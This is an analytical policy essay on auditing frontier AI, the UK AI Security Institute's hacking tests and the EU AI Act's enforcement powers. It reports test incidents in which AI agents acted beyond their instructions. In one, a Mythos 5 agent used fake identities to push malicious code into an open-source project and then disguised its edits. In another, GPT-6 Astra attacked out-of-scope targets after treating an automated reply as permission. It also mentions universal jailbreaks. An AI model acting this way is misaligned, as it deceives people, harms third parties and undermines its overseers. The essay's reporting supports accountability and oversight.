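In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The three largest laboratories were already discussing this in private, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

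A visiting auditor sees what the company has prepared, whereas an evaluator based there may hear about a failed test the same afternoon. Embedded evaluators may also come to like their hosts and soften their judgements. For this reason, bank regulators rotate the examiners they station inside the largest banks. The value of the pledges depends on whether the company can remove the evaluators and whether they can publish what they find.

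Some states are making outside checks harder to abandon. Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits, which become annual from 2028. Developers covered by the law cannot cancel an audit to avoid a bad result, as they could under the accord.

California has concentrated on the auditors. Crowell & Moring reports that the state enacted laws in autumn 2026 that create a process for validating them. The two bills on the subject, SB 813 and AB 1405, began in 2025. As introduced, AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct. An early version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. Such a defence gives companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

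### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the issuers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them. An agency that gave a poor rating could lose the customer to a more generous rival. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, this arrangement is the closest parallel to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

An auditor's temptation to conceal a client's failings depends on how many clients it has. Suppose a firm has four clients, each worth $1 million a year in profit, and finds a serious failing at one of them. If it reports the failing, that client leaves and the firm keeps $3 million. If it says nothing, it keeps all $4 million unless someone exposes it, in which case it loses everything. Silence therefore pays unless the chance of exposure is above one in four. For a firm with 20 clients the threshold is one in 20,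 but for a firm with a single client silence always pays. Large accountancy firms have thousands of clients, but there are only a few frontier developers, so losing even one would be expensive for an audit firm that specialises in them.

Accreditation makes it riskier for auditors to stay silent about problems, because the accrediting body can re-examine a sample of their audits and take away their right to work. The United States has had such a body for financial auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, and the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want would copy it. Accreditation only has this effect if clients must use accredited firms, which the accord does not require.

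Neutral assignment changes the auditor's incentives more. If someone else picks the auditor and pays it from a common fund, the client cannot replace it. The firm in the example then earns the same $4 million whether or not it reports the failing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors, fund them through industry fees and assign them to audits.

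The proposal has two weaknesses. First, the fees are opt-in, so a company that fears a strict auditor can stay out unless a law requires it to join or its customers press it to. Second, the clearinghouse would be federal, so a president who could pressure an agency could probably also pressure the office that assigns the auditors. This weakens one of the federation's reasons for preferring private auditors, its argument that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter*, have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence.

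A private fund would avoid that problem. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes one in which companies pool money under independent management. Companies did this with the AI Safety Fund, which the non-profit Meridian Institute ran. Independent management also eases antitrust concerns about competitors pooling resources. Assessors would need a record of testing AI systems and good security of their own. The article concedes that funding alone is not enough. A company that dislikes the results can also stop contributing, though this would hurt an auditor less than losing a direct client.

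Rotation would require a company to change auditors every few years. An auditor that knows a competitor will soon review its work has more reason to report what it finds. The EU requires listed companies to rotate their financial audit firms, while the US requires only the senior partners on an audit to rotate. In AI, a new auditor might need months to understand a developer's systems, and a company could soon run out of qualified firms. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient firm.

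The threat of a lawsuit can also make auditors careful, as long as they have enough money to pay damages. A small evaluation group could not compensate the victims of a large cyberattack. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, argues that liability depends on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards, which is impossible after a catastrophe. It concludes that frontier AI needs public licensing and testing before release. But auditors who face too much liability may write reports so cautious that readers learn nothing from them. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established good practice.

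These remedies would still allow a company under the accord to dismiss an auditor quietly. An American public company that changes its financial auditor has to announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the former auditor. A similar rule for AI auditors would cost very little, and the six signatories could adopt it without waiting for Congress.

### What private auditors can do better than an agency

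A private auditor can hire a specialist within weeks at a market salary. The US testing centre cannot match this on its flat budget, and six wealthy companies could easily pay for more testing than the centre can. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the necessary expertise has increasingly moved into the private sector.

Private firms can also specialise. One might be good at attacking test environments and another at finding planted backdoors, and a developer could use both. A firm can drop a test as soon as newer models make it obsolete, while an agency may need to consult the public first. If their contracts allow it, private auditors can publish results that a White House official would prefer to withhold. This is an advantage because the testing centre's results have been secret since June.

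Private auditors' hiring advantage over governments is limited, because the laboratories can outbid both. The auditors also lack the NSA's knowledge of how foreign intelligence services attack.

If six companies hire six auditors who use different methods, a hospital choosing between two models will have no way to compare the reports. An agency that tests every model the same way avoids this problem, and private auditors could too if they followed one standard. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, contains many of the accord's principles, including independent evaluation. Unless Congress passes it first, the bill will lapse in early January, a few weeks before the companies' internal standards are due.

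## The UK AI Security Institute as an evaluator of foreign models

British taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whereas the auditors that the White House accord calls for will work for the companies they check. AISI tests models from the same American companies and has kept publishing results since the White House stopped the US testing centre from doing so. Its results therefore replace part of what outsiders lost in June 2026. But the companies choose whether to give AISI a model, and no British law requires them to act on what it finds.

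Testing a foreign model is technically easy. Testers in London can send it tasks over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's machines in the United States. This arrangement also lets the developer end the test at any time by closing the testers' account.

### From safety to security

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute around the summit he hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A peer told the House of Lords in January 2026 that the institute's job was to test new kinds of AI before and after release (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The institute has outlasted a change of governing party. In November 2026 the Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, credited Sunak, a Conservative, with creating "a global asset" (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

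In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It was to focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) includes a complaint that the new name confused two distinct concepts. Safety and security are distinct, but they are hard to separate in practice. An agent that deceives a stranger without anyone telling it to is both a safety failure and a security problem, and the institute still studies such behaviour.

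The institute's budget is about eight times what Congress gives the US centre each year, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). It is almost six times the centre's funding as counted by Transformer, which includes the centre's loan. If the British budget were $83 million, for example, the two US amounts would be about $10 million and $15 million. The institute has more than three times the centre's staff.

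*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announces another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It does not divide the sum between them, so the institute's share is unclear.

The institute has close ties to the people who can use its findings. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, advises on the institute's hacking tests and turns the results into guidance for British organisations.

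### How the institute tests hacking skill

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

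These tasks each test a single skill, but a real attack on a company takes many steps across many machines. The institute therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out the whole attack. A range called The Last Ones has 32 steps, from exploring a corporate network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview finished the range in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

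The institute then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons, since two models with the same 45 per cent success rate would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time by chance. The newer version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence that it had improved because no model had solved that range before.

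Neither range had defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded from the first results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

The institute spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. It has stronger protections and no planted route for an attacker. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, the institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it on the first try.

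| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every run it finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

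A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. The range had automatic protection but no security team, some Windows protections were off, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal servers without first breaking into the outer ones. The result is still a large advance since April, when the best model failed most of its attempts on a much easier network.

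The institute also estimates the length of the tasks models can complete by themselves, measured by the time an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The length grows about 2.8 times in a year at the first rate and almost six times at the second. Mythos Preview then completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so the institute can no longer use them to measure how much better the next model is. Tests in this field quickly become too easy, and an institute that stopped building new ones would soon have little to report.

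### The July 2026 incident

In late July the institute compared an existing range with a new one, running seven models a total of 122 times. It disabled the developers' filters against hacking and gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

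In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another company's agent had left in public view and put a server containing attack code on the internet, where it did not work, according to OpenAI (2026).

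Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or about 3 per cent. These rates are less informative because the runs affected each other. One agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

The institute was partly to blame. It had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and errors in some of the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. A general security alarm went off on 28 July because data was leaving through Tor, an anonymity network, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

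The institute told OpenAI on 3 August and published its account the next day. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered it the same day. The institute published a week after the discovery, less than half the time California's SB 53 allows a developer to report confidentially to the state. A public body can be as reluctant as a company to admit a mistake, so this speed is to the institute's credit. It also planned an independent review by METR.

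Private testers have had similar accidents. On 29 July the security company Irregular told OpenAI that a test network had been open to the internet by mistake. A fictional target in the test had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one.

### The September report on GPT-6 Astra

The institute drew on earlier incidents when it tested GPT-6 Astra, this time in a simulation where an attack could hurt nobody. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker corrupts software that other people use. Astra completed such an attack on targets outside the scope of the test in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

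Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The institute then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet, so vague instructions don't fully explain the attacks. The test's main weakness is that Astra may have realised its surroundings were fake and behaved differently as a result.

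OpenAI's own tests were more favourable to Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both results can be true, because everyday coding rarely gives a model a reason to attack anyone. But a customer who read only OpenAI's summary would conclude that Astra was safer than Sol, although Astra was more than four times as likely to carry out an attack in the institute's test. This is a good reason to have a second tester that chooses its own questions. However, the institute published its findings more than three weeks after Astra's release, so early customers had to decide without them.

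### What developers changed

According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists several vulnerabilities that the institute found, as does Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse, followed by quick exchanges to repair the flaws. Anthropic wrote in the same month that one attack by government testers had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw.

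Safeguards have improved while the institute has been testing them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* compares how long the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, in successive generations of models. The time rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase, though the testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried. The institute can claim only part of the credit for the improvement, because developers had their own reasons to strengthen their safeguards.

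A developer can list a flaw without fixing it. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports a June 2026 exchange in the Lords in which a peer said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested the models before launch, but it isn't clear how many of the flaws Anthropic had fixed by then.

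The July incident had a more direct effect on how developers and the institute run tests. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and when a test has to stop. Anthropic said it would assess the Mythos 5 transcripts itself. The institute is adding live monitoring and tighter controls on what its agents can reach. But OpenAI attributes the stricter controls on its own training and evaluations to the Hugging Face break-in, so those controls are weak evidence of the institute's influence.

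### Access that others can withdraw

The institute's access depends on the developers and, increasingly, on Washington. Anthropic left the institute out of the first release of Mythos 5.1, and the White House asked companies to let the US government test new models first. The institute still tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The results appeared two weeks after OpenAI put the model on general sale, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI replied that the released model had tighter safeguards than the version the institute tested.

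A British law could secure some of this access. Parliament could require developers to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain, but this would give Britain little power over a model that a company sold only to Americans or kept for its own use. A British law also could not override American export controls like those of June. If Britain ordered a company to hand over a model and the United States banned its export, the company would probably obey the United States, because the American government could shut it down.

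The institute also does not publish everything. Some findings would help attackers, and many of the others appear in system cards written by the developer. Brundage and colleagues warn that outsiders can rarely judge from public information whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. He did not name the evaluator. Still, the institute has published detailed results on American models in every season since the US centre went quiet. White House officials cannot order it to stop, but British ministers could, and they may be tempted to if a report threatens an investment or a trade deal.

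No US official has to act on the institute's findings, but Britain can use them whatever the developer does. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to take old systems offline if they cannot maintain them. A hospital can follow this advice without OpenAI's cooperation. The findings also reach the top of government. On 29 November the institute wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it called this highly uncertain. He quoted the letter to MPs the next day.

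### The argument over a British AI bill

The government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but by January 2026 peers were complaining that it had stalled. In April the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, explained in a written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that he wanted the vast majority of AI systems to be regulated at the point of use. Under this approach the financial regulator supervises a bank's use of AI, for example, and nobody needs permission to train a model. This is reasonable for most software, but it would not have covered that summer's agent incidents, which happened during tests, before there was any use to regulate.

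At the Labour Party conference in September, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary energy and data centres and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Narayan's argument also does not apply to models that companies train in the United States and sell in Britain, which are most of the models the institute tests.

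Byrne's committee came to the opposite conclusion. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including no legal powers to access models, no duty to report incidents and no power to stop a dangerous system. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. A new regulator could then require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, and delay or prohibit a release. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, and the institute would supply the technical evidence.

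Burnham has since partly changed his position. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026) reports that on 30 November his office conceded that the existing approach might not always be sufficient. That day he called for prompt incident reports and for checks by independent experts, possibly embedded in the laboratories. But he asked companies to cooperate and did not announce a law requiring them to. The cyber security and resilience bill he promised to pass will require serious attacks on essential services to be reported within 24 hours. Nothing in his office's description of the bill would give the institute a right to see a model.

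### The case for voluntary access

The institute's defenders think it gets more from developers through voluntary cooperation than it would through compulsion. One peer said in the January debate that it provides a safety check "without stunting innovation". Narayan stressed in December 2025, when defending its work, that it works directly with developers to find and fix flaws before many people use a model. OpenAI also says its voluntary agreements with the British and American testers have produced real improvements in security.

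Legal compulsion could plausibly produce less access than voluntary cooperation. A law has to specify what a company must hand over, and a reluctant company will provide only that. Companies have voluntarily given the institute models with their hacking filters off and a newer version of a model it had already tested. OpenAI's engineers have also worked with the institute's testers on repairs. A company's lawyers might advise against such openness if the tester could use what it learned to block a product.

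Britain has never required developers to submit models for testing, so the institute's record cannot show whether a law would have produced less access. Companies may also cooperate partly because they expect a law if they refuse. The developers most willing to give testers access are probably not the ones that most need testing. A legal minimum would cover the unwilling developers, and the others could still offer more than the law required.

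The committee's plan for a separate regulator would preserve some of the trust that voluntary access depends on, because the institute itself could not punish anyone. Developers would still worry that what they told the institute would reach the regulator. An Australian parliamentary committee, addressing a similar problem with incident reports, has suggested barring regulators from imposing penalties based on certain information that companies must disclose. Regulators could still investigate independently.

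Australia may also give the institute's tests legal weight before Britain does. In November its government announced plans to require frontier developers operating there to accept independent evaluation. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the parliamentary committee suggested that companies training models abroad could meet such requirements through the network of national AI safety institutes. If Australia adopts that suggestion, an American developer might need the UK institute to test its models before it can do business in Australia.

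## The European Union's legal powers over AI developers

The European Union already has most of the powers that British MPs are asking for. Since 2 August 2026 its executive, the European Commission, has been able to demand documents from the developer of a powerful AI model, test the model itself, order changes and impose fines. It acts through its AI Office, under the AI Act of 2024. By early December it had sent developers several rounds of questions, but it had not announced any fines, orders or tests of its own.

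### Which models the rules cover

The strictest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the law firm Steptoe, a model is in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, but can argue that its model is an exception.

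This threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order and in California's SB 53. GPT-4 exceeds it but falls well below the American threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, so a developer that distils a rival's model may still be subject to the rules.

People who say that Europe has delayed the AI Act usually mean its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites both the missing standards and late preparations by national governments as reasons for the delay.

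The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale by then. OpenAI therefore has to meet these duties now for a new model, while a company that builds a recruitment tool on that model has another year to meet the high-risk rules.

### What developers must document and report

Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce the risks it creates. The developer must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and the machines that hold it.

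Under the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, a company that signs the Code writes a framework for assessing and reducing systemic risks. Before it puts a model on the European market, it also sends the AI Office a Model Report. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy, the report describes the model, the risks the company assessed and the safeguards it chose. The company can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to approve the report.

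Signatories must also name the attackers that their security is meant to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is close to level 3 on RAND's scale. The Code therefore does not clearly require protection against the most capable foreign intelligence services.

Companies also keep a lot of discretion over safety. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that developers still decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as choices. Lena proposes a public list of such choices so that regulators can compare them across companies. This would add little burden, since companies would still be free to make each choice themselves.

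The Code's deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm and runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

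OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have signed the Code, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025.

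A company that does not sign the code of practice still has the same legal duties. It has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which gives it more freedom in how it complies but less certainty that the Commission will accept what it has done.

### If someone steals a model's weights

Suppose an American company has signed the Code and sells a systemic-risk model in Europe. On 1 March 2027 its engineers discover that an intruder has copied the model's weights.

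The company must submit its first report by 6 March, explaining when the theft happened, whom it harmed, how events unfolded and what the company is doing about it. While the case remains open, the company must send updates at least every four weeks after that report, with the first due by 3 April at the latest. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists a root cause analysis among its contents. It is hard to say when a theft of weights is resolved, because the company cannot get the copies back.

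If someone steals a company's model and uses it to do lasting damage to a power grid, the company must report the damage within two days of learning of the model's role.

SB 53 would require a report of the theft only if someone died or was injured. EU rules go further, but largely because of the Code. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious harm to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that has not signed the Code could argue that a theft that has not yet caused such harm is not a serious incident. The Commission could respond that the company had failed in its separate duty to protect the model. Even the Code leaves some questions open, including the criteria for reporting serious incidents, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

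The public might learn nothing from these reports. Confidentiality rules protect what a company submits under Article 55, and neither the Act nor the Code requires the company to announce the theft. The AI Office could use what it learns to question other developers about the same weakness, but it could not freely publish the company's report.

A company has a much stronger financial reason to report an incident in the European Union than in California. *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If the chance of discovery is 2 per cent, the maximum expected fine is €12 million, compared with $20,000 under California's $1 million limit. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that reporting an incident does not count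 as an admission of wrongdoing. A report could still lead officials to a breach, however.

### From a request for documents to a recall

Under *Article 91*, the Commission can ask developers for the documents the Act requires them to keep, and for any other information it needs to judge compliance. In its request, the Commission must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

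If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The Office can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel. Under the European Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), its access may include the weights, the source code and the machines that host the model, and may be as broad as that of the developer's own employees. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would reveal the test questions.

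Unlike the UK AI Security Institute, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses it access. The other grounds for a fine are breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request properly, and ignoring a measure the Commission has requested. In each case, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can tell a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. If the model runs on the company's own servers, a recall could mean closing it to European customers. A recall would have much less effect on a model that people have already downloaded.

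An investigation can take a long time, so the July rules also allow interim measures. The Commission can keep a developer's model off the market before formal proceedings begin if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer has broken the Act. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

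### Enforcement since August 2026

By 31 July, OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission on their agents' break-ins, The Financial Express reported. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in Europe. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which was a Saturday.

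The Commission sent one set of requests to leading developers about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. It did not name the recipients.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies can decline to answer a simple request about certain AI systems. But Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, requires the developer to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not.

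On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

The AI Office then focused on OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, in Diário de Notícias, reports that on 6 November the office sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had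 changed since.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said both companies had reported incidents as the Act required. But she did not have complete information and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. The duty to report has therefore given Brussels information that California's law does not seem to have required, but even a large fine cannot make a company report an escape it has not noticed.

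On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or in January if the decision was delayed. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### The dispute over testing

Any case against the two companies will have to deal with an exemption for research, because the summer's break-ins happened during tests. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains.

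In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepts that the rules do not apply during testing but argues that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The companies could reply that the testing exemption depends on what the developer was doing, and that losing control of a model is not the same as putting it on sale.

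The Commission has two better arguments. The first is that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. An escape could therefore be evidence that a company had broken its duties for a model it already sold. Bloomberg's sources suggest this argument when they say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The second is that the exemption is for work before release, so it gives little help to a company that was testing a model already on the market.

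According to the European Commission (2024), a model can count as being on the market when its developer builds it into its own product. Some internal processes are exempt, but not if they use systemic-risk models. This weakens the argument that a laboratory can avoid the Act by running its strongest model only for its own staff, although it is less clear how the Act applies to a model still in training. The EU's courts may have to settle the matter, and a developer facing a large fine would have a strong incentive to ask them to.

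### Staff, testers and models not sold in Europe

The AI Office may not yet be able to use all the access it can demand. In 2025 the Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, but they also handle research funding, copyright and industrial policy, which leaves far fewer who can test whether a model will attack a power company. The Commission was still working on its own secure test environments in September 2026, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), while the British institute already has them.

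Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Commission has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. The Commission can also hire experts to run an evaluation, but must first consider any contracts they have had with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible check on conflicts of interest, but many of the people who know how to test these models have worked for AI developers.

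*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that critics within Europe also question whether enforcement is fast enough and has enough resources. More money for staff would help, but the laboratories can outbid the office for the same people, as they outbid the US testing centre.

The EU has more difficulty regulating models that companies do not sell in Europe. The Act covers American developers that put a model on the EU market, wherever they train it. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to selected US organisations, so it had a strong argument that European duties did not yet apply to that model. etailment reports that the Commission has declined to say which versions of the leading models are available in the EU.

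In the weight-theft example, a company that had never offered the stolen model in Europe could claim that it did not have to report the theft to the AI Office. The EU might then not learn of the theft, even though the thief could use the model against European hospitals.

Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI laboratories. Such a team could see a model long before its European release. For a model outside the Act's scope, the company would have to agree, and the US government might have to as well, since it could again use export controls to block access.

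### Opposition from Washington

President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase the tension. His administration lobbied against the Code of Practice before the experts finished it in 2025. According to Uuk, Washington opposes international AI regulation because it thinks regulation would hold back innovation. Virkkunen replies that regulation can build the trust that innovation depends on.

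The American complaint has some basis, because the companies that can afford to train the largest models are mostly American, and a rule based on computing power will mostly affect them. But Mistral has signed the same Code, and Arab48 reports that the first requests also went to Chinese companies. Virkkunen has pointed out that several American states are also investigating the incidents, which makes it harder to present the European questions as an attack on American industry.

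In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under another law, the Digital Markets Act, which is the EU's competition law for large platforms. Fining American companies over AI may be more difficult politically. European governments want access to American models and cooperation on their security, so the United States has more to offer or withhold than in a dispute over search results.

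### One worldwide procedure or a later European release

European rules often spread because companies find it cheaper to follow one procedure everywhere than to run several. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the Code's safety chapter might indicate which practices would shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide.

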